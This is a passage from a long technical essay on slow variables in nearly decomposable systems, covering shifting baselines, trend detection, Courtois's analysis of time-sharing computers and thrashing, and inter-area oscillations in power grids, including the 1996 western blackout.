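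Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, found almost no sign of the syndrome in interviews with 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England. Experience had no significant effect on what they thought the current, maximum or target numbers of six species were. One plausible reason is that people who monitor birds can consult past counts, much as the second caretaker can consult the wall, but the interviews didn't test this.

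A baseline can also move within one person's memory. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, matched 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States to local weather. People commented on unusual temperatures much less after a few years of them, and the pattern fitted a baseline set by the weather of two to eight years earlier. The mood of their posts stayed just as negative, so they hadn't grown comfortable with the weather.

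Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to projections of a strongly warming climate. The warming over the century is very large relative to the average for 1981 to 2010, but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. About a quarter of years seem cooler than expected by that moving standard.

If a quantity drifts at a steady rate $r$ and someone always compares it with its value a time $L$ earlier, the difference is $rL$, however long the drift has lasted. For the first caretaker, that is about 0.07 degrees an hour times 5 hours, or 0.35 degrees.

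Two to eight years is too short for one generation to replace another, so mostly the same people must have been adjusting their idea of normal weather. Staying with a project from start to finish therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed baseline, and even a persistent agent may need the number recorded on the wall.

### How many readings it takes

Real thermometers are noisy. Suppose each hourly reading of the room's average temperature has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The difference between two readings then has a typical error of 0.7 degrees, so under the caretakers' rule, nearly half the shifts would report a change even in a room at constant temperature.

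A better method is to fit a straight line through all the readings and look at its slope. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its random error, is

$$
\text{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}
$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in one reading, $t_i$ are the hours of the readings and $\bar t$ is their average. Five hourly readings lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 hours from the middle one. The squares add up to 10, and the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.16 degrees an hour. The room is cooling at only 0.07 degrees an hour, so in about one shift in three the fitted line would slope upwards, as if the room were getting warmer.

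With fifty hourly readings, the squared deviations of the reading times from their mean add up to 10,412.5, and the standard error of the slope falls to 0.0049 degrees an hour. The cooling over that period averages about 0.055 degrees an hour, eleven times the standard error, so a fitted line would show it clearly. Ten times as many readings make the slope estimate about 32 times as precise, because each new reading adds information and also lengthens the span.

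Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, used the same reasoning to estimate how many years of measurements would reveal a change in ozone or ultraviolet radiation. They counted a trend as real if its estimate was more than two standard errors from zero. Because the estimate will sometimes come out too low, the true trend must be about 3.3 times its standard error to have a 90% chance of passing that test. In the building, reaching that size takes about 20 hourly readings, or four full shifts.

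| Readings | Standard error (degrees an hour) | Cooling (degrees an hour) | Cooling divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, one hour apart | 0.158 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 20, one hour apart | 0.019 | 0.064 | 3.3 |
| 50, one hour apart | 0.0049 | 0.055 | 11 |
| 5, ten hours apart | 0.016 | 0.055 | 3.5 |

Five readings are enough if they are ten hours apart, as the bottom row shows. A caretaker confined to one shift can't get the same result by reading the thermometer every minute, because errors a minute apart tend to be similar. The extra readings would help if each had an independent random error.

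Weatherhead and colleagues found that autocorrelation, where a high reading tends to follow another high reading, lengthens the time needed to detect a trend, because random runs look like trends. In one example, detecting a trend of 5% a decade takes 16.3 years if the monthly errors are independent and 23.4 years if the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5. A sudden jump in the data, such as one from a new instrument, can add 50% or more to the detection time. If every caretaker brought a different thermometer, the log would contain a jump at every handover, so caretakers who share a log also have to measure in the same way.

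Factories have the same problem with machines that slip slowly out of adjustment. On the classic Shewhart chart, each point depends on one sample, and an alarm sounds when a point falls outside fixed limits. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such a chart is slow to catch small shifts, and that adding alarm rules makes false alarms much more frequent. The alternative is a cumulative sum, or cusum, chart, on which each point draws on every sample so far, according to documentation from the software company SAS.

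A cumulative sum (cusum) would let the caretakers hand over a single number. Each hour they would add to it the amount by which the reading falls short of 25 degrees. After 20 hours, the cooling would bring the total to about 14, while noise alone would typically move it by about 2. But this works only if 25 is the right reference, because a reference half a degree too high would bring the total to 10 in the same time with no cooling.

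### When slow changes pile up

In a closed, stable system, differences between modules die away rather than build up. The first room in the caretakers' story cools by at most 7 degrees, and it cools because the difference between the rooms is shrinking. Anyone who assumes that the room is still at 25 degrees will be wrong by a growing amount as it cools. The difference between the rooms would grow only if something kept driving it or if the slow mode were unstable.

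Take the steady push first. Let both rooms start at the same temperature, and let $z$ be the first room's deviation from the average of the building. Every hour a heater adds $d$ degrees to the first room and a cooler removes $d$ degrees from the second. The leak reduces the existing deviation to $\lambda$ times its size, where $\lambda$ is the mode's eigenvalue, and the machines add $d$:

$$
z(t+1)=\lambda z(t)+d
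$$

The deviation stops growing when each hour's loss equals each hour's push. Setting $z(t+1)$ and $z(t)$ to the same value $z^*$ gives $z^*=\lambda z^*+d$, and so

$$
z^*=\frac{d}{1-\lambda}
$$

With a push of 0.05 degrees an hour and $\lambda=0.99$, the deviation builds to $0.05/0.01$, or 5 degrees, so the first room ends up 5 degrees above average and the second 5 degrees below.

The same push could instead act on a fast mode, warming cubicle 1 and cooling cubicle 2 in the same room by 0.05 degrees an hour. Here $\lambda=0.395$, and the deviation stops growing at $0.05/0.605$, or about 0.08 degrees. It stays this small because heat crosses the thin partition easily.

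The factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ is close to the relaxation time when $\lambda$ is near 1. A slow mode therefore stores roughly one relaxation time's worth of pushing, here a hundred hours' worth, while the fast mode stores less than two hours' worth. The build-up is also gradual. Starting from zero,

$$
z(t)=\frac{d}{1-\lambda}\left(1-\lambda^t\right)
$$

which gives 0.25 degrees after the first shift and 3.2 after a hundred hours. Caretakers who compared only the start and end of their own shifts would miss the whole 5 degrees.

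The formula gives no finite value when $\lambda$ is exactly 1, as it is for the mode in which the whole building warms together. The building loses no heat to the outside, so a heater that warmed every cubicle by 0.05 degrees an hour would raise the temperature by 5 degrees every hundred hours without levelling off.

If $\lambda$ is above 1, the deviation grows on its own. A leaking wall can't cause this, but faulty controls can. For example, thermostats wired backwards might heat the warmer room and cool the colder one each hour by 2% of each room's deviation. The leak still removes 1%, so $\lambda$ becomes $0.99+0.02$, or 1.01. The same fault between two cubicles would raise the fast eigenvalue only from 0.395 to 0.415, and the difference would still vanish within hours. Slow modes have eigenvalues already close to 1, so a small fault can make them unstable. Some power grids have developed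 slow oscillations that grow in this way.

At $\lambda=1.01$ a deviation doubles about every 70 hours. If it starts at 0.1 degrees, caretakers who look only at changes within their own shifts don't see one of half a degree until the 94th shift, when the room is already 10 degrees off. Caretakers who compare the temperature with the number on the wall raise the alarm at hour 181, in the 37th shift, when the room is 0.6 degrees off. These figures again assume a perfect thermometer. This growth can't go on forever in a real building, but we can't tell from the linear equation what will stop it.

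### Four needs

Keeping the room warm takes more than noticing the change. Someone has to measure the room's slowly changing temperature, remember what it was, know what it should be and have the means to change it.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, apply a similar list from control theory to hazardous plants such as nuclear power stations. They hold that control requires a way to determine the system's state, a way to change it, a preference between outcomes, and a model that predicts what each action would do. Their list doesn't include memory because, in control theory, the state already contains everything about the past that affects the future. With exact readings from all four cubicles, a caretaker could predict the building's temperatures without a log. Real caretakers need a log because their readings are noisy and they can't tell from one reading of 20.6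 degrees whether the room is cooling, warming or holding steady.

The model determines where people look. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work, accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process is incorrect. Caretakers whose model leaves out the weak link believe that the wall is perfect, so they have no reason to read the room's average.

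| Need | What a record can supply | What it leaves to somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the slow variable | Which quantity to read, and how | Taking the reading, and noticing when a different quantity starts to matter |
| Remembering its past value | The past readings | Looking at them |
| Knowing what it should be | A written target | Choosing the target and deciding when to revise it |
| Having the means to change it | Instructions for using the heater | A working heater and the authority to use it |

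A record helps most with memory, although people may ignore it. Soga and Gaston think that where nature can't recover quickly, accurate information about the past is almost the only way to correct people's baselines, but they add that its effect is often limited and brief.

How caretakers record temperatures can help them notice slow change. Liu, Snell and colleagues compared continuous data, such as average temperatures, with yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The yes-or-no version raised the perceived impact of climate change by 0.4 standard deviations in experiments with 799 people, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025). The caretakers' log might work better with a column headed "more than half a degree below 25?" than with temperatures alone.

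A record of past values doesn't show what the value should be. The caretakers' log begins at 25 degrees, but perhaps someone had overheated the room and the cooling was welcome. The readings would be the same whether it was welcome or not.

After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman described a more serious failure of this kind in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. NASA had records of its flight reviews, including the arguments for accepting each risk. But he wrote that the criteria for flight showed a "gradually decreasing strictness", because officials took the success of earlier flights as evidence that the same risk was safe to accept again.

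Feynman traced this through the rules for the turbine blades in one of the engine's fuel pumps. At first, apparently, two samples had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Later NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, although a crack had already turned up at 1,375 seconds. Finally NASA stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. The standard had shifted gradually along with the hardware. A log of past flights couldn't have prevented this, because officials were using the log to justify each change.

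A fixed written target would have made each relaxation visible. But targets sometimes need to change, and someone with authority over both the target and the heater has to judge which reasons for changing the target are good. It isn't obvious that this person has to be present all the time.

### Why rare checks are enough

A slow variable changes little between visits. The heater and cooler push the rooms' temperatures by 0.05 degrees an hour, so neither room's deviation can grow by more than half a degree in ten hours. A manager who came every ten hours, read the log and could switch the machines off would keep the drift within the caretakers' original threshold. Noise doesn't rule out this schedule, since five readings ten hours apart were enough to reveal the cooling.

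The same manager would miss almost everything that happened between the cubicles, because a ten-degree difference inside a room can appear and shrink to a tenth of a degree between two visits. The manager doesn't have to act on that difference, since it disappears by itself, and the caretaker on duty handles anything that does need attention within the hour.

The manager can stay away for long periods only while the links between rooms stay weak. If someone props open a door between the rooms, the temperature gap may close in hours, and visits scheduled to track the slow mode will be far too infrequent. Someone on every shift therefore has to watch the door, even if most shifts don't need to work out how fast the room is cooling.

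## A time-sharing computer and the size of the error

In a time-sharing computer of around 1970, people at separate terminals shared one processor and one main memory. The processor ran one person's program for a fraction of a second and then switched to another. The system divided programs into pieces of equal size called pages. Main memory had room for only some of them, and the rest stayed on a rotating drum, which was slower. When a program needed a page from the drum, the processor ran another program while the first one waited.

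The computer scientist Pierre-Jacques Courtois saw that such a machine changes at two speeds. He discussed the idea with Simon at Carnegie Mellon University. Courtois described a hypothetical machine with twenty users, taking the figures for the users and their programs from measurements of a real time-sharing system, the Q-32. Each user thought for 32 seconds on average between requests, so together they sent at most about 0.6 requests a second, while the drum turned fifty times a second. The traffic between processor, memory and drum therefore settled long before the number of unfinished requests changed much. Courtois calculated that this separation would hold as long as the machine had far fewer than about 300 users.

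The separation is partly a result of design. Programs tend to use a few pages heavily before moving on to others, a pattern called locality, and engineers exploit it by keeping those pages in the fastest memory. If programs often needed the slow levels, the whole machine would be slow. Courtois also conjectured that designers can often use the same separation to decide how to divide an operating system into layers, with the fastest and most heavily used devices handled at the bottom.

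### Solving the modules one at a time

Courtois wanted to know the long-run probability of each possible state of such a machine, which is the share of its time the machine spends in that state over a long period. A machine with many programs has far too many states to calculate all these probabilities easily at once. A much smaller, invented machine shows how the method works.

Suppose the machine is either lightly or heavily loaded, and the processor is either running a program or waiting for a page. That gives four states: light and running, light and waiting, heavy and running, heavy and waiting. In that order, the chances of moving from one state to another in a single short step are

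$$
P=\begin{pmatrix}0.79&0.20&0&0.01\\0.60&0.39&0&0.01\\0.02&0&0.38&0.60\\0&0&0.20&0.80\end{pmatrix}
$$

Each row covers one present state, and its entries add up to 1. The chances of the next state depend only on the present one, so the system is a Markov chain. The two loads are the modules. A newly arrived program has to load its pages first, so the machine always enters the heavy load in the waiting state. A program can finish only while the processor is running, so the machine always leaves the heavy load from the running state. The coupling strength, which is the largest chance of leaving a module in one step, is 0.02.

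To solve each module alone, we first close it off by adding each state's probability of leaving the module to its probability of staying in the same state. Under a light load, the processor then goes from running to waiting with probability 0.20 and from waiting to running with probability 0.60, so it runs three-quarters of the time. Under a heavy load, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, so it runs a quarter of the time.

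Each module can be replaced by one state. The chance of going from light to heavy is 0.01 whatever the processor is doing. The chance of going from heavy to light is 0.02 while the processor runs and zero while it waits. In the heavy module the processor runs a quarter of the time, so the average chance is $0.25\times0.02=0.005$.

To solve the small chain, let $p$ be the share of time the machine spends under a light load. In the long run, the machine switches from light to heavy as often as from heavy to light, so $0.01\,p=0.005\,(1-p)$, which gives $p=1/3$.

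We recombine the probabilities by multiplying them. The machine is lightly loaded a third of the time, and the processor runs for three-quarters of that time, so the first state has a probability of $\tfrac13\times\tfrac34=0.25$. We calculate the other three probabilities the same way.

| State | Approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Light, running | 0.2500 | 0.2469 |
| Light, waiting | 0.0833 | 0.0810 |
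| Heavy, running | 0.1667 | 0.1639 |
| Heavy, waiting | 0.5000 | 0.5082 |

The largest error is 0.008. The estimated share of time the processor is running is 41.7%, compared with the correct value of 41.1%.

Four states are too few to save any work. But a system with a thousand states in ten equal modules can be split into ten problems of a hundred states each and one problem of ten states. The work of ordinary elimination grows with the cube of the number of states, so solving these smaller problems takes about a hundredth of the work of solving the whole system at once.

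### What the error depends on

In his 1975 error analysis, Courtois related the accuracy of the approximation to the coupling strength, the conditioning of the modules, and their indecomposability, which is how firmly each module holds together internally. In the example, we can vary the coupling strength and the indecomposability without changing the approximate answer.

| Version of the machine | Largest error |
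|---|---|
| As above | 0.008 |
| Links between modules one-tenth as strong | 0.0008 |
| Links inside the heavy module one-tenth as strong | 0.071 |

Weakening the links between modules tenfold makes the error ten times smaller, consistent with the general rule that the error is of order $\epsilon$. *Near Complete Decomposability* (Truffet, 2016) takes this rule as the starting point for work on error bounds. Weakening the links inside one module makes the error almost nine times larger, even though $\epsilon$ is still 0.02.

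The formula for a steady push explains why. Per step spent under a heavy load, the machine leaves from the running state with probability 0.005 on average and later comes back in the waiting state. This shifts 0.005 of the module's probability from running to waiting each step, and the module's own fast mode works to undo the shift. That mode has an eigenvalue of 0.2, so the shift builds up to

$$
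\frac{0.005}{1-0.2}=0.00625
$$

With the weaker internal links the eigenvalue is 0.92, and the same calculation gives 0.0625.

Conditioning measures how much a small change in a module's numbers alters its solution. The weak links between modules act as such changes, so they disturb a badly conditioned module more than a well-conditioned one.

The small chain is also sensitive to measurement error. If someone measures the 0.02 as 0.03, the estimated share of time under a light load rises from 33% to 43%. An error of the same size in one of the large numbers has much less effect. With 0.21 in place of 0.20 in the first row, the processor's share of running time under a light load falls only from 75% to 74%. Dayar and Stewart, in *On the Effects of Using the Grassmann-Taksar-Heyman Method in Iterative Aggregation-Disaggregation*, warn of this sensitivity in nearly decomposable chains in general,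 and note that the small chain has the same problem. The balance between modules depends on the ratios of small numbers, so anyone who follows the slow variable has to measure the weak links with special care.

Courtois also derived a way to calculate estimates accurate to order $\epsilon^2$ from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the separate modules. For example, a correction of this kind can subtract the shift of 0.00625 from 0.25, which gives 0.24375 as the processor's share of running time under a heavy load. For the light module, the same reasoning raises the share from 0.75 to 0.753125. Averaging the weak links again with these new shares, then solving and recombining as before, gives 0.2468, 0.0809, 0.1639 and 0.5084. The largest error is now 0.0002, about a fortieth of what it was. Courtois and Louchard (1976) analysed how accurately one can calculate the whole system's modes, as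 well as its long-run probabilities, from the separate modules.

Aggregation needs no correction if all states in a module have the same total chance of moving to any given other module, as the firms in the trading example did. A chain with this property is called lumpable. In *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, Dayar and Stewart expect few chains from real applications to be lumpable, but prove that every nearly decomposable chain is almost lumpable. They use this result to calculate upper and lower limits on the time spent in each module, though the limits are generally not tight.

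### An exact version and its price

Closing off the heavy module meant assuming that whenever the machine would have left the module from the running state, it stayed in that state instead. The machine actually leaves, spends some time under a light load and returns in the waiting state. The mathematician Carl Meyer's method, the stochastic complement, follows the machine only while it is in the module and omits everything that happens elsewhere, so a departure from the running state becomes a direct move to the waiting state.

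Meyer (1989), in *Stochastic complementation, uncoupling Markov chains, and the theory of nearly reducible systems*, developed the theory. In the form that Meyer and Wessell give, the complement of the heavy module $H$, with $L$ for the light one, is

$$
C_H=P_{HH}+P_{HL}\,(I-P_{LL})^{-1}P_{LH}
$$

Here $P_{HH}$ holds the moves inside the module, $P_{HL}$ the departures and $P_{LH}$ the returns. The matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse in the middle equals $I+P_{LL}+P_{LL}^2+\dots$, which adds up absences of every possible length. For the example,

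$$
C_H=\begin{pmatrix}0.38&0.62\\0.20&0.80\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0.60\\0.20&0.80\end{pmatrix}
$$

The 0.02 has moved from "running" to "waiting". With this matrix, the processor runs for $0.20/0.82$, or 24.39%, of the time under a heavy load. Treating the light module the same way and then following Courtois's remaining steps gives all four long-run probabilities exactly.

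The drawback is that one cannot calculate the 0.62 from the heavy load alone, because it depends on where the machine re-enters the module, and that depends on the rest of the system. In this example the re-entry point is obvious because each module has a single entrance. In general the inverse covers every state outside the module, so finding it can be almost as hard as solving the whole system.

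Iterative aggregation and disaggregation avoids most of that work. It starts with the approximate answer and solves each module again, including the estimated traffic from the other modules. This gives better shares inside the modules, which make the small chain more accurate and improve the traffic estimates. The cycle repeats until the numbers stop changing. In the example one round is enough, again because of the single entrances. According to *On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes* (2025), the most efficient methods for calculating long-run probabilities in such systems still use repeated aggregation and disaggregation.

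So workers who each know only one module can together reach the exact answer if they keep exchanging summaries and somebody solves the small chain. This assumes that the matrix stays fixed, because if the links changed between rounds, the numbers would have no fixed answer to converge to.

### Too many programs

In the hypothetical time-sharing machine, the fast module consists of the processor, the main memory and the drum, with a fixed number of programs sharing them. Courtois solved this module separately for each number of programs to find the share of time the processor spends running them. That share determines how quickly the machine finishes requests, and it is the only result from the fast module used in the slow calculation.

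Adding programs to memory makes it more likely that at least one is ready to run while the others wait for the drum. But it also leaves each program less room, because main memory holds only 48 pages. Three programs get space for 16 pages each, while twenty get space for only two each, and a program with so little space needs a missing page almost constantly. Beyond some point, the machine spends most of its time moving pages rather than running programs, which is called thrashing.

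The operating system can prevent it by limiting how many programs are active (sharing main memory) and making the rest queue. Courtois calculated the average number of unfinished requests for several limits. The other two columns follow from that number, because each user who isn't waiting for an answer sends a new request after 32 seconds on average, and each request needs 1.39 seconds of processor time.

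| Limit on active programs | Average unfinished requests | Requests finished per minute | Processor running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 35% |
| 2 | 7.49 | 23 | 54% |
| 3 | 5.25 | 28 | 64% |
| 4 | 5.71 | 27 | 62% |
| 10 | 15.7 | 8 | 19% |
| 20 (no limit in practice) | 19.1 | 1.7 | 4% |

On the same hardware and with the same number of users, a user waits about 11 seconds for an answer with a limit of three and about 11 minutes with no limit.

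The best limit on the number of programs in memory depends on how the programs affect one another. Courtois found that a single program gains little from having more than about seven places in memory. On that basis, six programs would fit comfortably, but the machine as a whole does best with three, because each request for a missing page joins a queue for the drum and delays other programs' requests.

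### Two stable levels

The building had a single equilibrium, and a slow deviation died away from wherever it started. The number of unfinished requests can behave differently. Let $n$ be that number and $u(n)$ the share of time that the processor runs programs when there are $n$ of them. Requests arrive at a rate of $(20-n)/32$ a second, and the machine finishes them at a rate of $u(n)/1.39$. The number tends to hold steady where the two rates are equal:

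$$
\frac{20-n}{32}=\frac{u(n)}{1.39}
$$

The left side falls in a straight line as $n$ grows, because waiting users send no new requests. The right side rises at first and then falls as the programs crowd each other out. The two sides can therefore cross three times.

At the lowest crossing, an extra request makes the machine finish requests faster than they arrive, so $n$ drops back. The same is true at the highest crossing, where so many users are waiting that few new requests come in, so both levels are stable. At the middle crossing, an extra request slows completions more than arrivals, so $n$ climbs to the upper level, while one request fewer makes it fall to the lower level.

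A machine at the lower level can work well for a long time until a chance burst of requests pushes it past the middle point, and it can then stay slow long after the burst is over. In Courtois's machine with a limit of three, the lower level is about one unfinished request and the middle point is about three. Courtois conjectured that the number of unfinished requests would move back and forth between values near the two stable levels. The Simon–Ando theorems still apply because the probabilities of the different values of $n$ follow linear equations, even though $n$ itself doesn't.

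A slow change in the number of users can also cause a jump. With a limit of three, the machine has only the lower level at 14 users and only the upper level at 25. The upper level first appears at a saturation point between these numbers. The average number of unfinished requests rises more slowly than the number of users below that point and faster above it. If one terminal were connected each month, each would have almost no effect until the machine neared saturation, so extrapolating from the early months would give no warning. Courtois published this analysis in 1975 in *Decomposability, instabilities, and saturation in multiprogramming systems*, as a more complete account of when thrashing can set in.

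Limiting the number of active programs doesn't always remove the upper level. With a limit of three, the upper level remains because, when others are queuing, a program loses its pages at the end of its turn and has to load them again later. But only three programs share the memory however many requests pile up, so the machine never works more slowly than it does with three programs and a queue. Without the limit, each new request slows the machine further, and nearly all twenty users end up waiting.

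An operating system that admitted another program whenever the processor was idle would make thrashing worse. During thrashing, the processor is idle because the system has already admitted too many programs, although at each moment an idle processor seems to need more work.

The better rule is just as simple to apply. The operating system counts the active programs and admits another if there are fewer than three, so it needs no record of the past and no forecast. The limit of three was itself chosen by forecasting, and it holds only for a particular machine and its users. Courtois found, for example, that the best limit rises when programs get shorter turns, because each program then has less time to fill its share of memory.

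## Power grids and oscillations between regions

In a power grid, a controller that holds one generator's voltage steady can also amplify slow oscillations between whole regions. Unlike thrashing, which comes from a bad local rule, this problem can arise even when the local rule is good.

### Regions joined by springs

Conventional power stations spin heavy rotors, and all the rotors on one grid have to turn in step. If one gets slightly ahead, it sends more power to the others, which slows it down and speeds them up. The connection acts like a spring, and because the rotors are heavy, they overshoot and swing back and forth. For two generators with voltages $E_1$ and $E_2$, joined by a line of reactance $X$ (roughly, its opposition to alternating current), the stiffness of the spring is

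$$
\frac{E_1E_2\cos\delta}{X}
$$

where $\delta$ is the angle by which one rotor leads the other. Long lines have a high $X$, and heavy power transfers need a large $\delta$, so both weaken the spring.

Generators in the same region usually swing against each other at around 1 to 2 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Whole regions swing against each other over longer, weaker lines at about 0.1 to 0.8 Hz. In western North America, for example, WECC (2013), which oversees the grid's reliability there, describes generators in Canada and the Pacific Northwest swinging against those in Southern California and the desert Southwest.

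An invented grid with four equal generators shows both kinds of swing. Generators 1 and 2 form one region, 3 and 4 the other, and a single weak line joins 2 to 3. If $\theta_i$ is how far generator $i$ has moved from its normal angle, then for small swings

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ddot\theta_1&=-30(\theta_1-\theta_2)-0.2\,\dot\theta_1\\
\ddot\theta_2&=-30(\theta_2-\theta_1)-4(\theta_2-\theta_3)-0.2\,\dot\theta_2
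\end{aligned}
$$

and the other region mirrors this one. One dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration. The 30 and the 4 are the stiffnesses of the springs, and the 0.2 is a brake that opposes motion.

| Pattern of generators 1, 2, 3, 4 | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | none, since all move together |
| 1, 0.88, −0.88, −1 | 0.31 Hz |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1.23 Hz |
| 1, −1.14, 1.14, −1 | 1.28 Hz |

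This grid has modules and weak links, like the insulated building, but its fast and slow motions are closer in speed because the frequency of a swing depends on the square root of the stiffness. Swings inside a region are only about four times as fast as the swing between regions. If the same numbers described heat flow, differences inside a region would settle about 16 times as fast as differences between regions.

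The fast swings don't die out before the slow one. Damping in the example shrinks every swing to 37% of its size in ten seconds, whatever its frequency, and the slow swing completes three cycles in that time. So there is no short-run equilibrium. One number per region still works, but for a different reason. In a fast swing, one generator in a region moves forward while its neighbour moves back, so the region's average hardly changes.

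### Finding the regions

In the 1980s the engineers Joe Chow and Petar Kokotović developed a time-scale analysis of such grids, called slow coherency. Two generators are slowly coherent if they move together in the slow modes, even if they swing against each other in the fast ones. A grid with $n$ generators in $r$ regions has one mode in which all the generators move together, $r-1$ slow swings and $n-r$ fast ones. The example has one slow swing and two fast ones.

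*Modeling and Quantifying the Impact of Wind Power Penetration on Power System* (2019) describes how to find the regions. The first step is to list each generator's entries in the slow modes, including the mode in which all generators move together. In the example, these are (1, 1), (1, 0.88), (1, −0.88) and (1, −1). The second step is to choose one reference generator per region so that the references' entries differ as much as possible, which here means generators 1 and 4. The last step is to write every other generator's entries as a mixture of the references' entries. Generator 2 is 94% generator 1 and 6% generator 4, so it belongs with generator 1. By the same calculation, generator 3 belongs with generator 4.

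The aggregate variable for a region is its centre of mass, the inertia-weighted average of its generators' angles (*Sparsity-Promoting Optimal Wide-Area Control of Power Networks*, 2013). Replacing each region in the example with its centre of mass gives a slow frequency of 0.32 Hz, compared with the true 0.31 Hz.

*Long Wavelength Coherency in Well Connected Electric Power Networks* (2021) found that slow coherency predicts the slow swings correctly even in grids with strong links between regions, although the method assumes weak links. The explanation, like the proof of the Simon–Ando theorem, starts with regions cut off from each other. Each isolated region has a mode in which all its generators move equally. After the links are restored, the slow swings are combinations of these modes, so they remain nearly uniform across large areas.

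### How a good regulator feeds a slow swing

Each large generator has an automatic voltage regulator, which changes the current in the rotor's windings to keep the voltage near its target. Engineers prefer these regulators to be fast and to have high gain, so that they respond strongly to small errors, because this keeps the voltage steady and helps the generator stay synchronized with the grid after a short circuit.

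When a region sends a lot of power over long lines, a generator's voltage can dip as it swings ahead, and the regulator responds by strengthening the rotor's magnetic field. The stronger field pulls the generator back towards the others, but it takes time to build up. The extra pull is therefore too weak while the generator is moving away and too strong while it is coming back, which adds energy to the swing.

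Suppose that in the example the regulators add a restoring pull of strength $k=1$ with a lag of $T=0.5$ seconds. For a swing with angular frequency $\omega$ ($2\pi$ times its frequency in hertz), the late pull removes

$$
\frac{kT}{1+\omega^2T^2}
$$

from the brake. The larger $\omega$ is, the less it removes.

| | Swing between regions | Swings inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Brake without regulators | 0.20 | 0.20 |
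| Regulators remove | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Brake that remains | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Result | Doubles about every 34 seconds | Halve about every 8 seconds |

The swings inside each region still die away, so an engineer who tested one region alone would find little wrong. But the swing between the regions now grows, which corresponds to an eigenvalue above 1 and can't happen with a leaking wall.

The usual remedy is a power system stabilizer. As Maio explains in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, it adds a signal to the voltage regulator so that the regulator helps damp the swing. The signal can come from the speed of the generator's shaft. The stabilizer shifts the signal's timing to compensate for the lag in the generator's field, so that the extra torque opposes the swing in the generator's speed. If the stabilizers in the example added 0.1 to the damping of the slow swing,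 the swing's size would halve about every 26 seconds instead of doubling.

A stabilizer can work from its own generator's speed, without data from other regions, because the slow swing affects the speed of every generator. But the engineer who tunes it has to know enough about the whole grid to expect the slow swing and estimate its frequency.

But a design can stop working when the network changes. On 6 April 2026, workers on the eastern North American grid took a 500-kilovolt (kV) line out of service near several solar plants, and voltages over a wide area began to oscillate at 0.22 Hz. The oscillations died out when the line was back in service. Initial analysis in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the solar plants' controllers had become unstable in the weakened network.

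### Modes that local controllers can't move

Stabilizers work because each generator can both measure the slow swing and push against it. In some systems, these abilities belong to different controllers. Suppose a room's temperature deviation grows by 1% an hour, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1.01. One caretaker has only the heater, and another has only the thermometer. If each acts only on local readings, no rule they follow can change that eigenvalue.

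Wang and Davison (1973), in *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*, called such modes "fixed modes". Let $A$ describe the system, $B$ how the controls affect it and $C$ what the controllers measure. Each controller multiplies its own measurements by gains of its choice, and the matrix $K$ collects these gains. It has blocks on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because no controller receives another's measurements. The fixed modes are the eigenvalues that $A+BKC$ has for every possible $K$ of this form:

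$$
\Lambda=\bigcap_K \operatorname{eig}(A+BKC)
$$

Local controllers can stabilize the system if and only if all its fixed modes are stable. Local linear controllers with memory can't move any mode that memoryless ones can't, as Alavian and Rotkowitz explain in *Fixed Modes of Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure*. They also note that the 1973 paper left out part of the proof.

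Communication does help, even when it is crude. Suppose the caretaker with the thermometer also controls a lamp that the other one can see. Half of the lamp's brightness carries over from one hour to the next. If the lamp's setting depends on the temperature and the heater's on the lamp, the matrix becomes

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1.01&k_1\\k_2&0.5\end{pmatrix}
$$

With gains such that $k_1k_2=-0.05$, its eigenvalues are 0.88 and 0.63, so the room is stable. The mode was fixed only while the temperature reading could not reach the heater. A designer can use the theorem to check whether suitable local rules exist, but finding them still requires a model of the whole system.

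### The western blackout of 1996

On 10 August 1996, temperatures in California exceeded 100°F, and the grid was carrying unusually heavy power flows there from the north, in a pattern nobody had studied. A 500-kV line in Oregon sagged into a tree and disconnected, and protective equipment then disconnected a neighbouring line.

Engineers state damping as a percentage. At 5%, each cycle of a swing is about 27% smaller than the one before, and at 0% the swing does not shrink. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that the loss of the two lines cut the damping of the 0.25 Hz north–south swing from about 8% to 2%.

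About five minutes later, more lines and the generators at the McNary dam began to trip. Power swings on the lines between Oregon and California then grew from about 25 megawatts (MW) to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds. They doubled about every 12 seconds, which corresponds to a damping of roughly −4%. The lines disconnected and the western grid broke into islands. About 7.5 million customers lost power, some for nearly six hours.

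Here the oscillation directly caused the collapse. The dispatchers could see power flows and voltages but had no live estimate of damping, and they did not cut the flow to California in time. The official investigation found that inadequate tree trimming, operating studies and instructions to dispatchers played a significant role. Even a careful study might have missed the danger, because when engineers later simulated the same events with the standard planning models, the simulated swings died away.

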